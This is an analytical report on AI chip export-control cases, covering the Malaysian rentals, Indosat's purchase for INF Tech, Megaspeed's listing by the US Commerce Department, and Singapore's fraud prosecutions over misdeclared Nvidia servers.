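Four weeks after the first statement, the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said that the ministry had so far found no evidence of AI chip smuggling, as Bernama reported in *MITI Finds No Evidence Of AI Chips Smuggling* (2025). That finding has no bearing on the rental, because nobody had accused the developer of moving chips. The day before, the ministry had introduced controls on exporting US-made AI chips or moving them through Malaysia, but these did not cover renting them out inside the country.

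A police investigation is more directly relevant to the case. In November 2026 the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said that police had been looking into US allegations of chip diversion since April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). They are examining whether Malaysia served as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies took part. The central bank and the tax authority are helping, and their records could show who put money into a company with local directors. But police opened the investigation two months before the Journal's article appeared, and Saifuddin did not mention the hard drives. He called the work very complex and announced no findings, and Malaysia has published no conclusion about the rental itself.

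### Indosat and INF Tech

The Journal described the Indonesian deal in November 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 of Nvidia's GB200 server racks for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so the total is 2,304, about a sixteenth of the number in Aolani's plan for ByteDance. The seller was Aivres, the Californian server maker that also appears in that plan.

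Aivres found a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Indosat bought the servers only after INF had signed a contract with it. The technology site Fudzilla dates the sale to mid-2024. The servers were in Indosat's Jakarta data centre by October 2025, so Aivres and Indosat had more than a year to question INF before it could use them.

PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation* reports that the servers were delivered to China. This appears to be a mistake, since the other summaries place them in Jakarta. The mistake is serious because sending the servers to China without a licence would have been diversion.

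The companies have said little publicly about their checks. Nvidia said, as it later did about Aolani, that it clears its partners before they receive products, but it did not say whether anyone had checked INF. INF said it did no research with military applications and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said all foreign customers, American or Chinese, went through the same regulation, adding, "If it clears all the regulations, we support it." Aivres did not respond to the Journal.

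Sinha's answer shows that Indosat treated customers equally, but it doesn't show what Indosat asked them. Few US rules then applied to civilian rentals, so INF could have cleared "all the regulations" without anyone examining its owners or its plans. INF's denial of military work may well be true, but none of the published accounts describes anyone checking it.

Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules. According to ZeroHedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*, a partisan retelling of the article, they added the condition that INF must not use the chips to help China with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. INF reportedly planned to train models for financial analysis and for scientific research such as drug discovery. Tom's Hardware reports that neither INF nor Indosat was on the Entity List at the time. Critics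 of such deals reply that Beijing can order any Chinese company to cooperate with the state. If so, even an honest description of INF's plans in 2024 offers limited assurance about how it will use its models later.

Tom's Hardware writes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have prevented the deal. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls in that administration, told the Journal more modestly that the rule would have given the government a chance to examine the customer as well as the exporter. Without it, she said, the government was "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence".

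Nvidia kept working with Indosat's owners after the publicity. In August 2026 Ooredoo, the Qatari telecoms group that owns Indosat jointly with Hong Kong's CK Hutchison, launched a multibillion-dollar computing platform for Southeast Asia with Nvidia and Nokia (Fortune, 2026). A repeat of the Jakarta purchase would be harder now, because in late November Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to hold back server shipments to Indonesia and three other countries in the region, according to *Nvidia Tahan Pengiriman Server Chip ke RI dan 3 Negara ASEAN* (Almira, 2026).

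### Tenant, end customer and ultimate parent

The tenant, the end customer and the ultimate parent are related differently in the two cases. Although Indosat was not a tenant, the table includes its purchase because a chip seller would have checked Indosat as the buyer.

| Contract | Signatory | End customer | Who owns the signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian rental from July 2024 | Singapore subsidiary | Chinese developer | Chinese developer |
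| Malaysian rental by March 2025 | Kuala Lumpur company | Chinese developer | Offshore holding company, owner not published |
| Indosat's purchase from Aivres | Indosat | INF Tech | Ooredoo and CK Hutchison |
| INF's rental from Indosat | INF Tech | INF Tech, possibly also Fudan University | Not published |

Asking who owned the Singapore subsidiary would have been enough to identify the Chinese developer as the end customer, provided the answer was honest.

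The Kuala Lumpur company was harder to trace. A check on its address and directors would have found only three Malaysian citizens. Its registry entry names the offshore holding company, but published information goes no further. If the developer owns the holding company, a full ownership check would still have led to China. If someone else owns it, the check could have ended with an ultimate parent in another country and missed the developer, even though the developer's engineers were using the servers. A provider therefore has to ask who owns the tenant and, separately, who will benefit from the work.

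Ownership mattered most when a company wanted to buy chips, because the headquarters test did not cover renting them. Some sellers doubted that the test still applied, and Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries appeared to have a way around it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this "a HUGE problem" (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

Indosat would have passed a simple check because it is a large, well-known company with its own data centre and an obvious use for servers. But one of its two owners, CK Hutchison, is based in Hong Kong, which US export controls treat as part of China. If CK Hutchison counted as Indosat's ultimate parent, Indosat would have needed a licence to receive the racks, regardless of who was going to rent them. Joint ownership does not by itself make CK Hutchison the ultimate parent, and the lawyers who spoke to the Journal saw no violation. A careful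 seller would have recorded which owner controlled Indosat and the evidence for that conclusion. The press accounts don't describe how Aivres or Nvidia dealt with the question.

INF signed the rental in its own name, so Indosat could easily tell that its tenant was Chinese. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen, but the headquarters test depends on where a company is based, not on its founder's citizenship. The role of Fudan University in Shanghai, where Qi heads an AI institute, is less certain. Fudan representatives reportedly took part in the negotiations, though only INF signed. They may simply have been advising Qi. If Fudan's researchers were also going to use the chips, the university was a second end customer, and a check on INF alone would have missed it. Fudan was not on the Entity List either, so its involvement would not have made the rental unlawful.

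PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese technology company, owns a third of the parent company of Aivres, the seller. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, but the restrictions did not extend to Aivres, which is based in the United States and does not publish its ownership structure. Indosat still had good reason to do its own checks on INF, because Aivres had introduced INF and stood to earn about $100 million in sales if Indosat accepted INF as a customer.

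### What a provider could have asked

Indosat could have started by asking why Fudan was represented at the meeting, whether anyone outside INF would have an account on the servers, and whether INF could pass capacity on to others. It could also have asked INF for a list of shareholders and a written description of the models it planned to train. If INF had been evasive, Indosat could have withdrawn with little loss, since it had not yet ordered the racks.

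In Malaysia, the change of tenant was a red flag. The supplier could have asked who had used the servers before, why a newly registered company was taking over, who owned the holding company and whose bank account paid the rent. The data centre's visitor records were also worth requesting. The supplier should have asked who employed the engineers from Beijing, although a company with three Malaysian directors can have good reasons to bring them in.

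Suppliers need to ask such questions again when a contract changes hands. Huang and Lin describe a Beijing technology company that took over a lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia, which the data centre had originally set aside for an American cloud company. If a supplier had checked only the American company, its check would not have covered the Beijing company.

The servers may also belong to an investment fund rather than to the data centre or a neocloud. Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. The fund's manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data centre. Ooi recalled hearing that investors should move quickly before the rules became stricter. In such an arrangement, the data centre may know only the fund, and a supplier would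 have to ask the fund's manager for the customer list.

In the hard-drive case, the Malaysian data centre already knew who its customer was and had suggested the new signatory, so asking better questions would not have helped. The questions had to come from a supplier, a lender or an auditor with the right to see the data centre's records.

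## Megaspeed: from Nvidia partner to the US Entity List

Unlike the rentals described so far, the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud, raises questions about where the chips are as well as who used them. Within about two years, Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that some of its hardware went on to China, which would be smuggling if true. Megaspeed says it has complied with the law, and Nvidia says it has found no sign of diversion. When BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November 2026, it cited a risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

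### The split from 7Road

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company whose owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces Megaspeed's history through Singapore's business register. The company was founded in September 2015 as 7Road International. In March 2023 it was renamed Megaspeed, and Huang Le Limited took it over. In November 2023 Swiftdata, a new Singapore company, became its sole owner.

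Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was Megaspeed's managing director from March to November 2023. Megaspeed then removed her from that role in its filings, but she was its chief executive when US investigators interviewed her in June 2025. The company says she left that August. Singapore's register now lists Tan Yong Pong as the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. A supplier who relied on the register could have missed that Huang was running Megaspeed.

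Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). "Creation" presumably refers to the change of name in March 2023, since the legal company was already more than seven years old. That is very little time to examine a new cloud provider's owners and plans, though Nvidia may already have known the business as 7Road.

Whether Nvidia checked Megaspeed again later matters more. BIS's headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023, the same month Swiftdata became Megaspeed's owner. Nobody has published evidence that the new rule prompted the change of owner. Once the rule took effect, the legality of a sale depended on who ultimately owned Megaspeed, and a check made in March would have covered a different owner.

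Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that its compliance team had found Megaspeed "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China", with no Chinese shareholders. He was replying to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), the most detailed published account of the company. The corporate filings were consistent with his statement, since they listed a Singaporean director as the owner of the shell company above Megaspeed.

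The newspaper's reporters found signs that Megaspeed's managers worked outside Singapore. The director was based in Shanghai. A human resources manager at the Singapore office said most of the directors were in China and seldom visited, and most of the clients were Chinese. The shell company's address belonged to an accounting firm whose staff didn't know how to reach its owner. These findings bear on where Megaspeed had its headquarters, which a register entry alone can't settle, but they don't prove Chinese ownership. Many small Singapore companies use an accountant's address, and a neocloud needs few people in its head office.

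The New York Times could not establish who provided the billions of dollars that Megaspeed spent. A supplier could have asked for the loan agreements or the names of the investors. Aaron Bartnick, a technology-security official in the Biden administration, told the newspaper that Megaspeed's ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned companies were among "many red flags". Nvidia officials said they had seen no red flags.

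A report by C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, treats Megaspeed as an example of opaque corporate ownership. The report has a separate category for 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that it identified as diverted to Hong Kong and China.

### About $2 billion of servers

Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion, according to import records that The New York Times obtained from a trade-data company. The first $1 billion worth arrived in about three months.

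Most of the hardware came from Aivres, the Californian server maker that also sold Indosat its racks. WireScreen, a corporate records database the newspaper used, classes Aivres as the US subsidiary of Inspur, the blacklisted Chinese technology company. PC Gamer reported a looser tie, a one-third stake in Aivres's parent. Aivres was the company best placed to question Speedmatrix, but it had a Chinese connection of its own. It did not answer the newspaper's questions, and what it asked Speedmatrix is not public.

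One import record shows that on 27 June 2024 Aivres sent Speedmatrix $25.4 million of servers by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. They contained H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China after the first US controls and which BIS restricted in late 2023, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. A careful seller might have noticed that the H800, with its deliberately slowed connections, was an odd choice for Megaspeed, which Nvidia believed would compete with American cloud companies. An innocent explanation is that sellers had H800s they could no longer send to China and offered them to other customers.

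The importer's address on the record was a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. Staff at the law firm next door said they rarely saw anyone there. Speedmatrix also had an office above a shopping mall in Johor, where an administrator, asked what the company did, replied, "It's not clear." A customs form often gives only the importer's registered office, so the servers may not have gone to the storefront. Aivres needed the address of the data hall where the servers would run and proof that Speedmatrix had leased it. Megaspeed used data centres in Indonesia and in Johor, at Sedenak Tech Park and Nusajaya Tech Park.

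Most of these shipments left before BIS published its detailed guidance on data-centre customers in May 2025. But BIS had told exporters for years to investigate red flags, and Speedmatrix's orders clearly raised them.

### The inspections and the end of sales

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak because the agency was suspicious of how much the company was buying. Three people familiar with the visit told The New York Times that Nvidia hardware there was still in its boxes. This worried officials because some companies show an inspector their hardware and later ship it elsewhere. Hardware can also stay boxed because the hall has no power yet or the installers are behind schedule. Megaspeed had received about a billion dollars' worth of equipment in the previous three months, so a backlog was quite likely. None of the published accounts mentions a second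 visit. An inspector who returned a few months later could have checked whether the hardware had been installed there by matching serial numbers on the running servers with those on the boxes.

US officials then passed on their concerns to Nvidia and to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities. Roughly half of the $2 billion in hardware arrived after the September visit. The date of the warning to Nvidia isn't public, so it is unclear how much hardware Nvidia supplied for Megaspeed afterward. Megaspeed may have ordered some of that hardware before the warning.

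The US government gave its own account much later, in a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) dated 16 November. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an in-person end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang.

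The statement leaves out why Nvidia stopped selling, whether it decided to before or after the visit, what the agents found, and where the check took place. It was presumably in Singapore, since Singaporean police took part. Megaspeed had an office there, but the newspaper found only two employees and some empty desks. Agents in Singapore could question managers and copy contracts, but not count servers in Johor.

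In October 2025 Rizzo said that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed that week, had "found no evidence of diversion" and had confirmed that it was running "a small commercial cloud". Nvidia also confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months. It did not explain why, although it had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed since June under the "no sell" decision. The statements don't contradict that refusal, because a company can reasonably drop a customer on suspicion alone. But an outsider who read them in October would have concluded that Nvidia was satisfied with Megaspeed.

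Nvidia's list was private, and Megaspeed was still not on the public Entity List on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). A landlord, lender or other chip seller that checked names only against the Entity List would have kept clearing Megaspeed for 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

After the June 2025 check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement includes a promise to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any. Singaporean police are separately investigating possible breaches of local law. As of 24 November 2026, no criminal charges against Megaspeed had appeared in the documents and press reports covered by Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

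### Comparing imports with installed chips

The evidence available to outsiders is mostly a comparison of how many chips Megaspeed's companies imported with how many they installed. The first estimate comes from customs records and the second from leases and site visits. If the first is much larger, the remaining chips are somewhere else.

Bloomberg published such a comparison in December 2025, using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from a firm called Big Trade Data. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of the article, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 GPUs, by November 2025. More than half of the GPUs belonged to the Blackwell generation. The total is more than twice the New York Times figure, which covered only Speedmatrix's imports over about a year.

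According to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, a one-sentence summary of the same article, Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centres. Nvidia answered that it had inspected the sites several times and that all the chips were there. Thairath Online reports that Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

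Nvidia and Bloomberg may have started from different totals. Nvidia's invoices would list Aivres as the buyer of many chips that ended up with Megaspeed. If Nvidia's inspectors worked from an incomplete list, they could have found every chip on it and still missed thousands that appear in the customs data. Nvidia has not published its list or its count. Its description of a "small" cloud also fits badly with 136,000 GPUs, nearly four times as many as Aolani planned to buy for ByteDance.

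Electricity supply offers another rough test. Aolani's plans imply about 2 kilowatts per GPU, at which 136,000 GPUs would need around 270 megawatts. Older chips use less, and at 1.4 kilowatts each they would need about 190 megawatts. Two of Megaspeed's Malaysian leases have since become public, one for 68.4 megawatts and the other for 18. Together they could have powered between 43,000 and 62,000 GPUs, so at least 74,000 would have needed space elsewhere. Megaspeed also had sites in Indonesia, and nobody has published a full list of its leases, so this gap does not show that any chips are missing. A supplier with that list could have done the calculation before shipping any GPUs.

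The count of imported chips may be wrong. Customs records describe servers in abbreviations and don't always give the number of GPUs. The June 2024 record lists "H800 80G MODULES*1", which could mean one chip or one board carrying eight. Bloomberg's totals also work out to about $34,000 per GPU, half of what each of Aolani's Blackwell chips would have cost, including its share of the rack. This may be because Megaspeed bought many older or smaller chips, or because the count is too high.

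If the gap is real, it still has several possible innocent explanations:

- Some chips may have been in warehouses, waiting for a data hall to open. This is plausible for a few months but expensive for longer. At Bloomberg's average price, 20,000 idle GPUs would tie up about $680 million.
- Megaspeed may have had sites that Nvidia did not visit and Bloomberg did not know about.
- Customs data may count the same server twice if it entered Malaysia first and Indonesia later.
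- Megaspeed may have sold servers to other companies in the region. Such sales could be lawful without a US licence at the time.

Faulty chips sent back for replacement could also inflate the import figures, but hardly by tens of thousands. Double counting is the easiest of the other explanations to test, because a server that left Malaysia lawfully should appear in both Malaysian export records and Indonesian import records. Invoices would show whether chips were resold, and warehouse receipts would show whether they were stored. Megaspeed has published none of these documents.

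Serial numbers would provide the best evidence. A count shows how many servers are in a hall, but not whether they are the ones Megaspeed imported or whether an inspector has already counted them at another site. A full inventory would list every GPU's serial number and location on a single date. Nvidia or Aivres could then compare the list with what they shipped.

Megaspeed may be preparing something like this. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs and verify its export compliance, Liang reports. Tan signed the statement as chairman and chief executive. The inventory could clear the company if the firm gets access to every site and gives the results to investigators or the public. However, Megaspeed is paying for the review and has not named the firm.

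### Alibaba and the Shanghai site

Bloomberg also reported that Megaspeed rented Nvidia computing capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites. If so, a large part of its business resembled Aolani's with ByteDance. At the time, renting to Alibaba did not usually require a licence, and a customer of that size would explain why a young company wanted so many chips.

Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, according to Liang, whose newspaper had earlier reported that the money was allegedly for buying Nvidia servers. If Apex did help pay for the servers, that would partly explain where Megaspeed got its money. It would also raise the question of whether Speedmatrix was buying for itself or on behalf of Alibaba, which would have needed a licence to buy the same servers. The terms of the arrangement, which are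 not public, would help show which it was, especially who bore the loss if the servers stood idle and who could claim them if Speedmatrix failed to pay.

Alibaba has said that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal means to protect its rights and reputation. The denial does not address who financed the chips.

According to Free Malaysia Today, Bloomberg reported on 28 November 2026 that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The United States had not allowed Blackwell chips of this class into China, so if the report is accurate, someone probably broke US export law. The allegation is more serious than a gap in customs data because it concerns chips at a known place in China.

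A former executive's connection to a building does not show that the chips in it came from Megaspeed. Smugglers have supplied Chinese buyers through many other companies, and Megaspeed says Huang left 15 months before the article appeared. If investigators obtained a few serial numbers from the Shanghai servers, Nvidia could look up which server maker bought the chips, and the server maker could identify its customer. A match with Speedmatrix's shipments would be the first public proof of diversion in the case.

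### The Entity List addition

BIS filed the rule listing Megaspeed (Federal Register document 2026-23999) on 23 November 2026, four days after its remote-access rule took effect. Nvidia's chief executive, who had resigned less than two weeks earlier, returned to the post a few hours before the listing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

The rule covers seven companies:

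| Company | Country in the rule | Reported connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The neocloud itself |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Subsidiary of Alibaba |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Subsidiary of Megaspeed |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Subsidiary of Megaspeed |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary of Megaspeed |
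| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Subsidiary of Megaspeed |

The licence requirement covers spare parts as well as chips, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The listing doesn't take away the servers Megaspeed already has.

In the rule, BIS says it listed the companies because of the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. US regulations also allow officials to list a company for past or current involvement in harmful activity, but BIS relied on the risk. Bot Mutiny, which quotes the rule at length, notes that the rule names no chips that reached an unauthorised user and no site they passed through. Some headlines went further than the rule. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), for example, gives "China Chip Diversion" as the reason in the rest of its title.

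A committee of officials from several departments makes these decisions, and it doesn't have to notify the company first or hear its side. The process is meant to be quick and preventive, and it requires much less evidence than a criminal conviction. BIS may have more evidence than it published, particularly after more than two years of investigation, but the listing doesn't independently confirm the press reports. Megaspeed did not respond to questions about the listing, but had earlier said that it complied with all applicable laws.

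Two details of the list could also cause a name check to miss a company. "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, but the rule lists PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, so a search limited to Indonesian entries would miss it. Malaysia's trade ministry counts only two of the seven firms as Malaysian, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). The rule also gives "7Road International" as another name for both the Singaporean and the Thai company, so a supplier with old files should search for that name too.

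The other trap is assuming that the list covers companies it doesn't name. In 2025, BIS wrote a rule extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of Megaspeed is not automatically covered. Alibaba isn't either, and the suspended rule wouldn't change that, because it applies to companies that a listed company owns, not to the listed company's parent. Supplying an unlisted affiliate of Megaspeed would still be risky, since the seller would have to be sure the goods weren't meant for a listed company.

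### The landlords

Bridge Data Centres, the Bain Capital company that also houses ByteDance in Malaysia, had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed. In February 2026, Bridge told its lenders that Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company, had taken over all of it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* describes Bridge as having terminated Megaspeed's contract after the US investigation began. Bridge made the change nine months before Megaspeed was added to the Entity List, when the public evidence was mainly press reports.

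On 24 November 2026, the day after the listing, DayOne began telling its lenders that it was moving to end its contract with Speedmatrix, to which it leased 18 megawatts. Malaysia advised data centres the same day not to serve the seven companies. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) adds that DayOne was preparing to sell shares in the United States, which gave it another reason to drop a blacklisted tenant quickly. It is not public whether DayOne had looked into Speedmatrix earlier, after the first press reports in October 2025.

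The published record of checks on Megaspeed is uneven:

| Who checked | When | What they looked at | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2023 | Application to become a partner | Approved within four days |
| Nvidia | Not published | Ownership | No Chinese shareholders |
| Aivres | Not published | Not published | None |
| BIS | September 2024 | Data centre in Malaysia | Hardware still in boxes |
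| BIS | May 2025 | Request for Nvidia's sales records | None |
| BIS and Singaporean police | June 2025 | Megaspeed in person, and its chief executive | None |
| Nvidia | Several times in 2025 | Data centres in Southeast Asia | No evidence of diversion |
| Bridge Data Centres | Not published | Not published | Replaced Megaspeed by February 2026 |
| DayOne | Not published | Not published | Moved to end the lease in November 2026 |

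Aivres knew what it had shipped, and the landlords knew how much electricity the servers used. Comparing their records could have revealed a discrepancy, such as Aivres reporting 10,000 GPUs for a hall that drew only enough power for 2,000. But Aivres and the landlords had no obvious reason to share their figures with each other. Nvidia could have asked both for them as a condition of supply, and BIS could have demanded at least the records of Aivres, the American seller. Neither Nvidia nor BIS has said whether it did.

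Ending a lease also creates a problem for investigators, because the servers have to be moved. An 18-megawatt hall can hold about 9,000 modern GPUs. Neither Bridge nor DayOne has said how many Megaspeed had installed, or who would record their serial numbers when they were removed. In December 2025, Nvidia promised to inspect Megaspeed's sites again "in the near future". Four months later, it declined to say whether it had visited the Bridge site recently or knew that Megaspeed had lost its space there.

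## False statements about the end user: prosecutions involving Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, as the Ministry of Home Affairs restated in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Sending an Nvidia server to Malaysia in breach of US rules is therefore not in itself a crime in Singapore, but lying to the server's seller can be. Since February 2025, Singapore has charged five people and six companies in a case based on such alleged lies. US prosecutors can charge the illegal export itself. Their cases range from a few million dollars to $2.5 billion, and some involve Hong Kong.

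### Singapore's case against Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life

An anonymous tip started the investigation. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations, seized records and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia, a group of Singapore companies. The third, Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, police say.

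K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, told reporters the following week that the servers came from Dell and Super Micro, might contain Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. He said "we do not know for certain at this point" whether they stayed there (Gao and Hawkins, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025). He did not link the servers to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer whose supply of Nvidia chips US officials were then investigating.

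In April 2026 prosecutors also charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to mislead Dell, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July they added Super Micro and Asus to the suppliers allegedly deceived. They now allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three executives repeatedly told suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying, knowing this was false. Wei, Woon and Lim each face eight such charges, and three Aperia companies face eight in total, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

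Police say Li twice told Super Micro in November 2023 that his company planned to keep the servers and rent them out, and that he was only an employee there. If so, he was passing his company off as something close to a neocloud. He also faces charges of fraudulent trading, helping someone access another company's bank account without permission, and helping a director of another company neglect his duties.

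Aperia may have run a real neocloud. One of the charged companies is Aperia Cloud Services (II), and IntelliNews' *Singapore's chip fraud scandal has global repercussions* (2025) describes Wei as the chief executive of Aperia Cloud Services. But the police have not described the group's business, and the name doesn't show whether it rented out GPUs, or how many. A working cloud business would have made the orders look normal, because cloud companies have an obvious reason to buy hundreds of servers.

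The police have not published the total value of the servers. IntelliNews put it at $250 million for Aperia and $140 million for Li in March 2025, before the charges involving Asus. The police allege that Wei put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million and received another S$3.2 million in his bank accounts. Together that is about US$32 million, roughly an eighth of the reported value of Aperia's purchases, so passing servers on was very profitable if the figures are right.

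Wei has pleaded not guilty to all 11 of his charges, and Aperia also denies wrongdoing, according to Wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing, The Edge Singapore reports. Press accounts up to November 2026 mention no verdicts.

The servers have been difficult to trace because they passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market, so Singapore's records could cover only part of the journey. The Ministry of Home Affairs said police could not rely on what companies had declared in Singapore and needed records from the countries where the servers started and ended up. It said Super Micro had provided "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to US authorities since July 2025 had produced little. Super Micro had said it was cooperating (Prior, 2026, *Singapore Authorities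 Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims*).

A fraud charge avoids part of this difficulty because prosecutors don't have to find the servers in a particular laboratory in China. They still have to prove that Aperia was not going to be the end user and that its executives knew it. In the same investigation, which also covers Megaspeed, police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over possibly inaccurate declarations.

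### The 917 servers

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over servers that Aperia had allegedly passed on. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, both Singapore companies. Police say the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the transactions to between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi faces 41 charges, apparently one for each transaction. Prosecutors have also charged both companies.

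These charges follow from the earlier ones. Aperia International allegedly told Dell that it would be the end user, and the 41 transactions took place while its executives were allegedly making such statements. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. If prosecutors prove that Aperia handed over 917 servers, they will have strong evidence that it was not their end user. They would still need to show that its executives planned to hand them over when they placed the orders. Police have not said whether Superphi and NJ Global Financial kept the servers or, if not, where they sent them.

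Li is less closely linked to the others. Police announced his charges together with Aperia's, and both cases involve Super Micro, but the published charges include no allegation that he worked with Aperia or Shi.

AsiaOne reports that Shi was charged with consenting to fraud. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes the offence as consenting to money laundering by the two companies, which fits the penalty better. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, the maximum for laundering, while fraud by false representation carries up to 20. A buyer who never spoke to Dell can be prosecuted for laundering if it acquired servers that it had reason to think someone else had obtained by lying. A neocloud that is offered nearly new AI servers should therefore ask what the seller promised the manufacturer.

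The 917 servers would hold about 7,300 GPUs if they were standard eight-GPU machines. If IntelliNews's $250 million covers the same machines, each cost about $273,000, or $34,000 per GPU. That matches the average price in Bloomberg's figures for Megaspeed's imports, so the two numbers could well be for the same hardware. The police have not confirmed this.

### Hong Kong in the US smuggling cases

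US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so sending restricted GPUs from Texas to a Hong Kong warehouse without a licence is illegal even if they stay there. A Hong Kong company that only pays for the chips or books the freight is harder to judge, because it may know little about the goods or their destination. A seller should find out whether the company is receiving the chips, paying for them or booking the freight.

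The firmest evidence comes from a Texas case in which Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. At $34,000 each, that would be about 4,700 GPUs. The total includes attempted exports, so it does not show how many reached China.

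Two months later the department announced charges against two other men, Gong and Yuan. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company to get around US export controls, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, also led to the seizure of more than $50 million worth of GPUs bound for China and other restricted places.

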